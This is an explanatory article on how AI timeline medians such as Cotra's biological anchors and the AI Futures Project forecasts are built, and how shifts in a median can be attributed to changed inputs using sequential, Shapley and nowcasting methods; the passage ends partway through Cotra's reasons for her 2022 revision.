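# Why published AI timeline medians moved: tracing each revision to its inputs

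## What a timeline median is and how a model produces one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters spread their probability over many years and usually summarize it with the median, the date by which they give AI a 50% chance of having reached that level. A median of 2040 leaves half of the probability for later years and for the possibility that AI never gets there.

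Forecasters predict different milestones, so two medians are comparable only if they are for the same event. Forecasts from around 2020 are mostly for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Later forecasts are for narrower events. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman Coder (SC) is a somewhat stronger version of an AC. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists at almost all intellectual work.

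Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written while she worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set the pattern for quantitative models of TAI. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, treats as an update of hers, with an added term for AI that speeds up its own development. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Cotra is now on its technical staff, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo directs, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and a new forecasting model that December. In November 2026 its researchers Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would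 likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group's older medians, which were far from this forecast, are out of date but still illustrate how its models work.

### Requirement, starting level and growth

The computation used to train a neural network is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Compute-based models treat training computation as the main bottleneck. Their inputs are a requirement (how much the milestone takes), a starting level (how much the largest training run uses today) and a yearly growth rate.

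Raw FLOP are a poor measure over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Modellers therefore use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If algorithms are four times as efficient as in 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁶ in 2020 terms. Modellers can also leave the supply of FLOP unadjusted and lower the requirement each year, as Cotra did, which gives the same result. One weakness, which the AI Futures Project pointed out in its August 2026 update, is that effective compute always depends on some benchmark or index, because "the same performance" has no meaning until someone picks a way to measure performance.

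Growth in effective compute is the product of three factors: growth in spending on the largest training run, growth in the computation a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten adds the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out. *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives her rates for the years after 2025. Spending doubles every 2 years, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and the computation needed for a fixed result halves every 2 to 3 years. If that last halving takes 2.5 years, the yearly factors are 1.41, 1.32 and 1.32, and effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

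Because growth multiplies, the calculation is easiest in logarithms, where each unit is one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten:

years to milestone = (log₁₀ requirement − log₁₀ current effective compute) ÷ log₁₀ yearly growth

Suppose the milestone requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is close to the middle of Cotra's range. A $1 billion training run in 2025, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 7.9 orders of magnitude (OOM) less. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, or about 0.4 OOM, it would reach the requirement in about 20 years, around 2045. Cotra's full model gives a later median, 2052, partly because its growth tapers off. The model caps spending on a single run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP and assumes the price of computation stops falling after about six OOM of improvement.

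An error of one OOM in the requirement shifts the date by a fixed amount, about 2.6 years at this rate of growth, while an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on Epoch AI's data, puts the actual growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate the same 7.9 OOM take under eight years. In Davidson's model and most later ones, growth also isn't constant, because AI that helps with research speeds it up.

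### From one date to a distribution

The formula returns a single date for a single requirement, and nobody knows the requirement. Cotra's answer was to anchor it to biology. For her central family of estimates she assumed a model that runs on about as much computation as a human brain and asked what it would cost to train:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder design of artificial networks. P is the number of parameters, or adjustable values inside the network, and is about 3 × 10¹⁴. KP^α is the number of data points needed to train a network of that size, with α around 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six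 times the data. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of subjective time the model must process for each data point. It might be a second for predicting the next word, or a year for a skill that shows its results only after a year of work.

With her central values, the formula gives very roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for each subjective second of H. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Changing H alone across that range moves the central estimate from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, added three other anchors, and weighted each by how likely it was to describe the workable route that needed the least compute. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary, and the weights are Cotra's.

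| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to 10³ seconds | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H of 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H of 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 15% |
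| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The weights add up to 35% before the medium-horizon row and 65% once it is included, so the halfway point falls near the middle of that row, at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This is approximate because each row is itself a wide distribution and neighbouring rows overlap. Cotra also cut off the low end, reasoning that if a transformative model needed no more computation than the largest runs of 2020, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least have made a great deal of money trying.

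Each possible requirement now has a date, the year in which effective compute reaches it. The probability that the training run is affordable by a given year is the probability that the requirement is at or below that year's effective compute. Higher requirements always mean later dates, so the median requirement gives the median date. At the growth rate above, each OOM of uncertainty in the requirement becomes 2.6 years of uncertainty in the date. Cotra's distribution spans more than 20 OOM (*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*), so the dates are widely spread, with a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

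Cotra gave a 10% probability to none of the anchors holding, and assumed no TAI this century in that case. Because that 10% has no date, an average date can't be computed, but a median can, since it depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it.

One objection to this set-up is that nearly all of the forecast's width comes from uncertainty about the requirement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the halving time of compute prices. The largest error turned out to be in the growth rate, and a distribution over growth rates would have put more probability on early dates.

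### Time horizons in place of the brain

By 2025 forecasters had a different kind of evidence about the requirement. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It has nothing to do with Cotra's effective horizon length beyond the word. The simplest horizon-based forecast picks the horizon at which AI could take over a company's coding and extends the trend until it gets there:

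years to milestone = log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon) × doubling time in years

Suppose, for illustration, that the current horizon is one hour and the required horizon is a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings away. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Reaching the required horizon would take 6.3 years at the slower pace and 4.1 years at the faster one.

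The required horizon is still a guess. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the requirement might be 100 years. Those two guesses are about ten doublings apart, or nearly four years even at the 2025 pace. METR's measurements also may not carry over to messy, real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on such work are much shorter than on METR's tasks and have grown more slowly. If he is right, a straight extension of METR's trend predicts the milestone too early, unless the forecaster has set the required horizon high enough to compensate.

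The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. A constant doubling time gives an exponential curve. The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, because it expects AI to eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, and the measured horizon must then become infinite. If each doubling in the example above were 10% shorter than the one before, the 11 doublings would take 2.5 years instead of 4.1, and the curve would pass every finite horizon within 3.7 years.

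The AI Futures Model relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of to the calendar, because simply extending METR's trend assumes that chips, money and staff will keep growing as they have. The effective compute at which the horizon should reach the level for an Automated Coder replaces Cotra's brain-based requirement. The rest of the method is the same, except that the growth rate now varies over time. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the requirement, one from coding uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers) and one from AI companies' revenue.

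### Four different summaries

A model of this kind has many uncertain inputs, so modellers run it thousands of times. In each run, the computer draws a value for every input from that input's distribution and calculates when the milestone is reached. The median of the simulations is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone.

A quicker method is to set every input to its own median and run the model once. The resulting date is useful for comparing two versions of a model because only one trajectory needs explaining, but it can differ a good deal from the median of the simulations. Suppose the gap is 6, 8 or 18 OOM and growth is 0.4, 0.8 or 1.0 OOM a year, with every value equally likely. The middle values give 8 ÷ 0.8, or 10 years. But the nine possible combinations give waits of 6, 7.5, 8, 10, 15, 18, 20, 22.5 and 45 years, and the median of those is 15. When only one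 input is uncertain, as with Cotra's requirement, the two methods agree.

The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the highest probability. It usually comes before the median, because AI cannot reach a milestone in the past but may take many decades to get there. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The span from 50% to 90% is about ten times as long as the span from 10% to 50%. A forecaster with such a distribution can call 2028 the most likely year and still think the milestone will more likely than not come after 2030. Forecasters themselves use "most likely" loosely. When asked about the AI 2027 scenario in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said one could debate whether the phrase meant the median or the mode. The AI Futures Project had already separated the terms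 in January 2026, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, after several newspapers compared its old most likely year with the date its new model gave with median parameters.

The all-things-considered forecast is what the forecaster believes after adjusting the model's output by judgement. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he set his own median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. For TED-AI, he put his median about 1.5 years before the model's because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Cotra's adjustments roughly cancelled out, and she rounded 2052 to 2050.

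A model's output can differ widely from what people believe, even when they supply the inputs themselves. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* fed estimates from participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk into Cotra's model. The model produced earlier dates for TAI than the participants gave when asked directly.

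## How to attribute a change in a median to its inputs

A forecaster who publishes a new median has usually changed several inputs since the last one. Attribution means dividing the shift in the median, in years, among those inputs. This is difficult because the inputs interact. For example, lowering the compute requirement by one OOM shortens the timeline by two years if effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, but by only one year if it grows by 1.0. The number of years attributed to a lower requirement therefore depends on which growth rate is used.

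A hypothetical forecaster estimates the wait for a milestone by dividing the gap between required and current effective compute by yearly growth. She starts with a gap of 12 OOM and growth of 0.5 OOM a year, so the wait is 24 years. She then lowers her estimate of the required compute by 2 OOM, which cuts the gap to 10 OOM, and on the same day raises her growth estimate to 1.0 OOM a year. The new wait is 10 years, so her date moves 14 years earlier.

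### Three ways to divide the 14 years

The simplest procedure is to change one input at a time. The forecaster starts with her old model and changes only the requirement, which gives 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 years, 4 fewer than the original 24. She then restores the old requirement and changes only growth, which gives 12 ÷ 1.0 = 12 years, 12 fewer than the original. These reductions add up to 16 years, but the date moved by only 14. The sum is two years too high because removing two OOM from the requirement shortens the forecast by four years at the old growth rate but only two at the new one.

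She could also start from the new model and put back one old value at a time, which *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) calls leave-one-out attribution. With the old requirement the wait goes from 10 years to 12, and with the old growth rate it goes from 10 to 20. The parts are now 2 and 10 years, which add up to two years less than the total. Either set of numbers measures what one change would have done by itself, but neither divides the 14 years between the two changes.

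A forecaster can change the inputs in sequence, leaving each one changed before moving on to the next, and credit each input with the shift in the median at its step. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the steps must add up to the whole shift. This procedure is called a waterfall or a walk. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe it as common practice in banks, which have to explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's.

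The attribution depends on which input changes first. If the requirement changes first, the wait falls from 24 to 20 to 10 years, which attributes 4 years to the requirement and 10 to growth. If growth changes first, the wait falls from 24 to 12 to 10 years, which attributes 12 years to growth and 2 to the requirement. Both splits add up to the full 14 years, but the requirement counts for twice as much in the first. The portfolio paper gives a more extreme example with two features of an investment strategy. The feature that comes first is credited with the entire performance, and the other with none.

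Sometimes the changes have a natural order. If the forecaster had lowered the requirement in March, published a wait of 20 years, and raised growth in September, then attributing 4 years to the requirement and 10 to growth would accurately describe how her published median moved. It still wouldn't show that 4 years is a better measure of the requirement's effect than the 2 years it gets when growth is changed first.

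The third procedure is to go through every possible order and average. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. With k inputs there are k! orders, and

share of an input = (1 ÷ k!) × sum, over all orders, of the shift at the step where that input changes

The requirement accounts for 4 years in one order and 2 in the other, so its share is the average, 3 years. Growth accounts for 10 and 12, so its share is 11 years.

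| Procedure | Lower requirement | Faster growth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from the old model | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| One at a time, from the new model | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| In sequence, requirement first | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| In sequence, growth first | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Shapley average | 3 | 11 | 14 |

With two inputs, the Shapley average splits the overlap equally. The reductions from changing each input alone add up to two years more than the total reduction, so each input's share is one year less than the reduction from changing it alone. In their earlier *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), Mei and Lin also recommend averaging over all orders to divide a forecasting error among the models that feed a bank's loss estimate.

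An equal split is only a convention, though. Neither Shapley share shows that the new median would have been 20 years without the change in growth. The average is most useful as a neutral summary when there is no good reason to prefer one order.

The exact Shapley value also requires more runs of the model. If the old and new forecasts are already available, it needs up to 2^k − 2 extra runs for k inputs, one for each mixture of old and new inputs, while a single sequence needs k − 1. For five inputs the exact value takes up to 30 extra runs, and for ten it takes up to 1,022. When there are too many mixtures to run, Mei and Lin suggest drawing orders at random. The shares from each order still add up to the full shift, so their averages do too, but each average share has a sampling error, which the analyst should report.

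The attribution also depends on how the forecaster counts her inputs. Suppose she treats growth as two inputs, better hardware and better algorithms, and each rises from 0.25 to 0.5 OOM a year. Averaging over the six possible orders now attributes 2.9 years to the requirement instead of 3, although the forecast is the same. If she allows only orders in which the two halves of growth are next to each other, the requirement again accounts for 3 years. Mei and Lin call this a hierarchical attribution and advise choosing the groups before looking at the results. The difference is tiny in this example, but with many strongly interacting inputs it could be large enough to tempt someone to pick the grouping that suits them.

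### Why medians do not add up

So far each input has had a single value. Attribution is harder with a simulation, because the median depends only on the results near the middle. Suppose a simulation gives waits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, all equally likely, so the median is 30. Shortening the last two waits by 5 years each removes 10 years in total but leaves the median at 30. Shortening only the middle wait, from 30 years to 22, removes less in total but lowers the median by 8 years.

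An attribution of the median can assign zero to a very important change. For example, new evidence that rules out most of the very long waits makes the forecaster much more confident that AI will reach the milestone this century, but it may not move the median. Repeating the attribution for the 10th and 90th percentiles would detect such a change.

The effects of two changes on a median can also fail to add up when the changes are unrelated. In the original five waits, cutting the 30-year wait to 22 lowers the median by 8 years. Cutting the 40-year wait to 24 instead lowers it by 6, because 24 becomes the middle value. With both cuts, the waits are 10, 20, 22, 24 and 50 years, and the median is 22, so the total shift is 8 years, not 14. The order matters again. The cut to the 30-year wait accounts for 8 years if made first and 2 if made second, while the cut to the 40-year wait accounts for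 6 if made first and 0 if made second. Their Shapley shares are 5 and 3 years.

In this example, the effects on the average wait add up, since the first cut lowers it by 1.6 years, the second by 3.2, and both together by 4.8. The second cut therefore matters twice as much as the first for the average, although it matters less for the median. But a forecast like Cotra's has no average wait, because some of its probability isn't assigned to any date. A better measure is the probability that AI reaches the milestone by a fixed date. In the example, the probability of a wait of 25 years or less rises from 40% to 60% with either cut and to 80% with both, so each cut adds 20 percentage points. These effects add up because the cuts apply to different scenarios. If both changes shortened the same waits, they would interact here too, and the forecaster would again have to choose an order or average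 over all the orders.

The forecaster has to rerun the whole simulation for every combination of old and new inputs and take the median each time. It is easier to divide up the shift in a single run with every input set to its median, but those shares apply only to that run.

The reruns also add noise. If 2.5% of the probability falls in each year around the median, then with 1,000 random draws the standard error of the median is about 0.6 years. Two runs with different draws could easily differ by several months by chance, and a reader might mistake the difference for the effect of an input. Using the same draws in every run removes much of this noise.

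### What the passage of time does

The invented forecaster made both forecasts on the same day. Suppose instead that she made the old one in January 2020, with a wait of 24 years, and the new one in January 2024, with a wait of 10. Her wait fell by 14 years, but four of those years passed between the forecasts. Her date moved from 2044 to 2034, so the shift to explain is 10 years.

The share of the shift attributed to each input changes as well. At 0.5 OOM a year, the old model predicted that effective compute would grow by two OOM between 2020 and 2024, leaving a gap of 10 OOM by the time of the new forecast. Had she kept the old growth rate, the wait in 2024 would have been 20 years and the date still 2044, so faster growth accounts for the entire shift of 10 years. The forecaster has to bring the old model forward to the date of the new forecast, using the progress it predicted, before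 she changes any inputs.

Economists have a formal version of this rule. Official figures for GDP come out weeks after the end of a quarter, so central banks estimate current growth from monthly, weekly and even daily data, which is known as nowcasting. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets with arbitrary pattern of missing data*, developed a way to fit such models when the data arrive at different times and frequencies. They also showed how to trace each revision of the estimate to the data that caused it, a method that Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, explain in detail. The model predicts GDP and every other series at once. When a new figure comes out, the analyst subtracts the model's prediction from it, and the difference is the "news":

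revision = sum, over all new figures, of weight × (actual figure − predicted figure)

Series that carry more information about GDP get more weight. If every new figure matches its prediction, the estimate doesn't change.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) of 5 April shows the calculation line by line. The estimate of annualized growth for the second quarter rose from 1.62% to 1.95% in a week. The largest contribution came from the Institute for Supply Management's (ISM) index of manufacturing employment. The model predicted 53.3 and the actual figure was 57.5. Multiplied by its weight of 0.051, that surprise added 0.21 percentage points. A report on private payrolls from the company ADP lowered the estimate by 0.11 points even though it showed 129,000 new jobs, because the model had predicted about 227,000.

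Even if a new AI system is far better than the last, it gives a forecaster no reason to move her timeline earlier if it is only as good as she predicted. A forecaster who cites rapid progress as the reason for a revision should therefore also say how much progress she had expected.

The formula from Bańbura and colleagues covers new observations, but not corrections to old data or uncertainty about the model's parameters. The New York Fed reports these separately, and in that week they came to 0.07 points for data revisions and 0.004 for parameters. *The nowcast revision analysis extended* (Hayashi and Tachi, 2021) shows how to break both down by variable. Order doesn't affect the "news" formula, because the revision is a weighted sum and the weights take account of all the new figures together. A median date isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, so timeline forecasters can compare new inputs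 with their predictions, but they still have to choose an order, or average over all of them, to divide the shift.

The passage of time can also move a median, even when all the inputs stay the same. In the earlier example of five equally likely waits, if 21 years pass without the milestone, the waits of 10 and 20 years are no longer possible, and the median of the remaining three is 40 years after the original forecast instead of 30. Similarly, Lifland's December 2025 forecast gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027. If that date passes without one and he learns nothing else, his new median should be the date by which he originally gave a 55% chance, since half of the remaining 90% falls between mid-2027 and that date. In practice he will have learned a lot by then, and evidence of fast progress could outweigh this drift toward later dates. An attribution should still list the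 drift separately, because otherwise it would be attributed to another input.

### Parameter, structural and milestone changes

The "news" method works as long as the model stays the same. The New York Fed (2023) suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because of uncertainty around the pandemic and resumed it two years later with a new model. A list of surprises in the data could not explain the difference between an estimate from the old model and one from the new. Timeline forecasters replace their models more often than that, so it helps to separate three kinds of change.

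A parameter change is a new number in an unchanged model. If the invented forecaster reads a better study of chip prices and raises growth from 0.5 to 0.6 OOM a year, her equation stays the same, but the 12 OOM now take 20 years instead of 24. All the procedures above apply directly.

A structural change adds an equation, feedback or input that the earlier model lacked, or corrects a faulty one. Suppose the forecaster adds a feedback in which AI begins to help with research once effective compute has covered half of the 12-OOM gap, which doubles growth from 0.5 to 1.0 OOM a year. The first 6 OOM still take 12 years, but the last 6 take only 6 years, so the wait falls from 24 years to 18.

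If she lowers the requirement at the same time, so the gap is 10 OOM, the wait is 15 years and she has 9 years to divide between the two changes. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) treats the equation as one more thing that can change. The analyst runs the old equation with the new inputs and the new equation with the old inputs, then averages each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes can be made. The old equation with the smaller gap gives 20 years, and the new equation with the old gap gives 18. Adding the feedback shortens the wait by 6 years if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is 5.5 years, and the lower requirement gets the other 3.5.

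The new equation can't run on the old inputs alone, because they include no value for how much AI speeds up research. The forecaster needs a bridging version, which is the new program with the new part switched off. In this example, she sets the speedup to 1, which keeps growth at 0.5 OOM a year. The bridging version must reproduce the old wait of 24 years. If it gives 23, she has changed something else in the program and must find it first, or she will wrongly attribute that one-year difference to the feedback. If the revision corrects a faulty equation, the bridging version is the old program with only that correction.

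Some changes don't allow a bridging version. Mei and Lin require every mixture of old and new to be a forecast that can run and makes sense, and they note that a new model may need data in a form that didn't exist before. They advise combining the dependent changes and reporting a single share for all of them. A forecaster who has rewritten everything at once may be left with one entry, "new model", which is accurate but not very informative.

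A milestone change is a change in the event the forecaster is dating or in the conditions attached to the forecast. Suppose her old median is 2040 for AI that can replace a company's programmers, and her new median is 2040 for AI that can also replace its researchers. She thinks replacing the researchers takes another 1.5 OOM, which at 0.5 OOM a year is three more years, so the old model would have given 2043 for the new milestone. Her median looks unchanged, but for the same milestone it is three years earlier. Adding or dropping a condition, such as "assuming no deliberate slowdown", distorts the comparison in the same way. Running the old model on the new milestone and measuring the revision from that result corrects for this. Real revisions often contain more than one kind of change, which a single total for "changes to the model" can hide.

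### The falling cost of solar modules

Energy researchers have had to solve a similar problem, because many things about solar modules improved at the same time. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, divided up the fall in cost from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They began with an equation for the cost in any given year. It has three components, which are silicon, other materials, and costs such as labour and electricity that depend on the size of the plant. Each component is a product of factors such as the price of silicon, the efficiency of the module and the share of output that isn't defective. When one variable changes, its contribution through each component is

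representative cost × ln(new factor ÷ old factor)

where the representative cost is the change in that component divided by the change in its natural logarithm. Adding up the three components gives the variable's total contribution, and the contributions of all the variables add up to the full change in cost.

The formula also works for the invented forecast, because gap ÷ growth is a product of two factors. The representative wait is (24 − 10) ÷ ln(24 ÷ 10), or 16.0 years. The requirement's share is 16.0 × ln(12 ÷ 10), or 2.9 years, and growth's share is 16.0 × ln 2, or 11.1 years. These are almost the same as the Shapley shares of 3 and 11, and calculating them requires no extra runs of the model. The formula doesn't work when the output isn't a sum of such products, so it can't be used for the median of a simulation in which AI speeds up research.

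Kavlak and colleagues found no single dominant cause. Higher efficiency accounted for 23% of the fall, cheaper materials other than silicon for 21%, the price of silicon for 16% and using less silicon for 14%. Larger wafers and larger plants accounted for 11% each and fewer defects for 7%. The remaining variable, the basic level of plant costs, had the opposite effect, so its share is −4%. When contributions have opposite signs, it is clearer to give them in years than in percentages. If one input moves a median six years later and another moves it five years earlier, their shares of the one-year shift are 600% and −500%.

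The results also depend on the period. Plant size accounted for 8% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 but 36% between 2001 and 2012, when typical plants grew from about 13 to 1,000 megawatts a year. Over the full period its share was only 11%, because most of the fall in dollars came before 2001. Similarly, a forecaster who compares her latest median with her first may find that the main cause of her latest revision explains little of the total change.

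The answer depended heavily on the equation, which is the most relevant point for timelines. A 2006 study by Gregory Nemet had attributed 46% of the decline between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8%. Nemet's model made all costs depend on plant size, whereas theirs exempted materials. Nemet's model also left out the cost of materials other than silicon, which Kavlak and colleagues found to be one of the largest causes. An attribution can add up to the whole change and still give the wrong shares if the model behind it is wrong.

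Starting from a full equation also guards against double counting. Silicon per watt falls both when wafers get thinner and when modules get more efficient, so an analyst who lists it alongside efficiency will count part of the efficiency gain twice. Kavlak and colleagues avoided this by measuring silicon per module. A timeline modeller can make the same mistake with algorithmic progress by both raising the growth of effective compute and lowering the compute requirement to account for it.

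Finally, the shares show how much each variable contributed, not why it changed. Kavlak and colleagues assigned the reasons in a separate step. They attributed changes in efficiency, wafer area and silicon use to research and development, fewer defects to learning on the factory floor, and changes in plant size to economies of scale. They relied on judgement for these assignments and tested others to see whether the conclusions held. Similarly, an attribution can show that faster growth brought a forecast forward by 11 years, but not whether a new dataset, a conversation or a change of mood led the forecaster to raise her growth rate.

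### What outsiders need to repeat an attribution

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a breakdown of a shift of about five years. To check a breakdown like this, outsiders need working code for both versions of the model and the value or distribution of every input in each, including any correlations between inputs. They also need the date of each forecast, the exact milestone and its conditions. If the model's structure changed, they need the bridging version too. Mei and Lin add the random seed and, if the analyst sampled orders at random, a record of the orders sampled.

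The forecaster could release much less and still help readers by publishing the median for every combination of old and new inputs. In the example, that is four numbers (24, 20, 12 and 10 years), from which anyone can work out every row of the table above. With five groups of inputs, it is 32 numbers. A reader who dislikes the order in which the forecaster updated the inputs can then use another one without running any code.

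The list must also include the forecaster's own adjustments. Banks correct their models' results by judgement, and Mei and Lin treat these corrections as they do any other input. Suppose a model's median moves from 2050 to 2036 while the forecaster's all-things-considered median moves from 2050 to 2040. The changes to the model moved her median 14 years earlier, and her judgement moved it 4 years later. If she publishes only her all-things-considered medians, readers can't distinguish this from a 10-year change in the model alone.

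Confidential data can keep outsiders from reproducing an estimate exactly, even after a careful release. The New York Fed shared its code and a year of data, but it couldn't share a handful of series that belong to other organizations, so the files don't reproduce its published estimates exactly. The missing series include the ISM indexes, one of which made the largest contribution in the week of 5 April 2019. Outsiders would have the same problem with a timeline model that relies on an AI company's internal figures.

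## Cotra's revision from about 2050 to about 2040

Cotra did most of the work on her biological anchors report between May 2019, three months after the release of GPT-2, and July 2020, a month after GPT-3. She released it for comment that September in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the estimates were "very much in flux". Her own beliefs were close to the model's output. In August 2022 she published new probabilities as her personal view, not as the output of a revised model.

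| Chance of TAI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 | 14 |

Cotra's probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, so the odds rose from 15:85 to 35:65, a factor of about three. By her own estimates, then, what she had learned since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her expected wait fell from 30 years to 18, but two of those 12 years had passed since 2020, so the revision to explain is 10 years.

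Cotra wrote that in 2020 she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days, and she expected her new numbers to be volatile too. Both forecasts leave out events, such as regulation, that might halt AI research. One reader objected that a 20-year delay from regulation would make any forecast of this kind look bad in hindsight. That is a fair criticism of the dates, but it doesn't affect the difference between them.

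Cotra gave seven reasons for earlier dates, roughly in order of importance, and a shorter list of reasons for later ones.

### A lower bar and shorter horizons

Her first reason was that she had set the bar for a transformative model too high. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Such models would act as a vast number of extra scientists and speed up technology of every kind. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most research and engineering in machine learning (ML), because AI that greatly speeds up AI development would soon produce AI that can do the rest of science. In her example, a field that is ten years of work away from building an AI scientist would be one year away if it suddenly got AI developers that made progress ten times as fast.

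Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Cotra also thought AI development was unusually easy to learn from short tasks, so requiring the model to automate only that field reduced both its size and its effective horizon length H, the subjective time it must process per data point.

The example assumes that human labour is the bottleneck in AI research. One reader replied that computation is often the bottleneck, even in small experiments. The reader attributed surprisingly fast progress on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), to simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with massive computation. If half of the ten years in Cotra's example is spent waiting for computation, making the other half ten times as fast reduces the total to five and a half years rather than one. Another reader accepted that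 automated search could find many small improvements to ML methods but saw no reason why these should add up to an explosive feedback loop.

The second reason was about meta-learning, or training a model to be good at learning. In 2020 Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The obvious way to train that ability is to have the model master many difficult skills from scratch, such as a hard video game or a new branch of mathematics. Each attempt counts as one data point, so H is roughly the time a person would take to learn the skill. This had raised her median for H to several subjective hours.

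By 2022, Cotra had not seen much evidence that meta-learning took less compute than she had thought. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, such as translating English sentences into French, but a bilingual person would also see that pattern at once. Some people cited EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learns from relatively little play, as evidence. Cotra replied that it took a couple of hours per game to learn facts such as which way the paddle moves, which a person grasps in 15 to 60 seconds. A reader thought the comparison unfair because the person already has years of experience with moving objects. Cotra said she would be more impressed by a model that trained on many games and then learned an unfamiliar one within a few hours.

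Cotra came to think that the first transformative models might not need this ability. A model that speeds up AI research could do work similar to its training data, which is plentiful and includes public code, companies' private code and even recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Code also contains much of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper omits most of the thinking and experimentation behind the result. Cotra still expected AI to become an efficient learner eventually, but only after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated research.

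Her third reason was a new anchor, "GPT-N", for a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. The short-horizon anchor of 2020 had spread its probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over values of H from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds. The mean on that scale is about 32 seconds, but a language model predicting the next word has an H of about 1 second, and Cotra now gave significant weight to that value. She allowed that developers might also fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, as long as this took far less data than the original training. She had considered this possibility in 2020, but it seemed more important once the lower bar had made short horizons plausible.

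### Growth, scaling and the starting figure

The 2020 report had simply extended past trends in spending, computing prices and algorithmic progress. Cotra's fourth reason was that these trends respond to how much people invest in research. If early AI products make money, companies will invest more than the past trend implies, and AI that does part of the research will add to the total research effort. She credited Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, with the point and Davidson with developing it.

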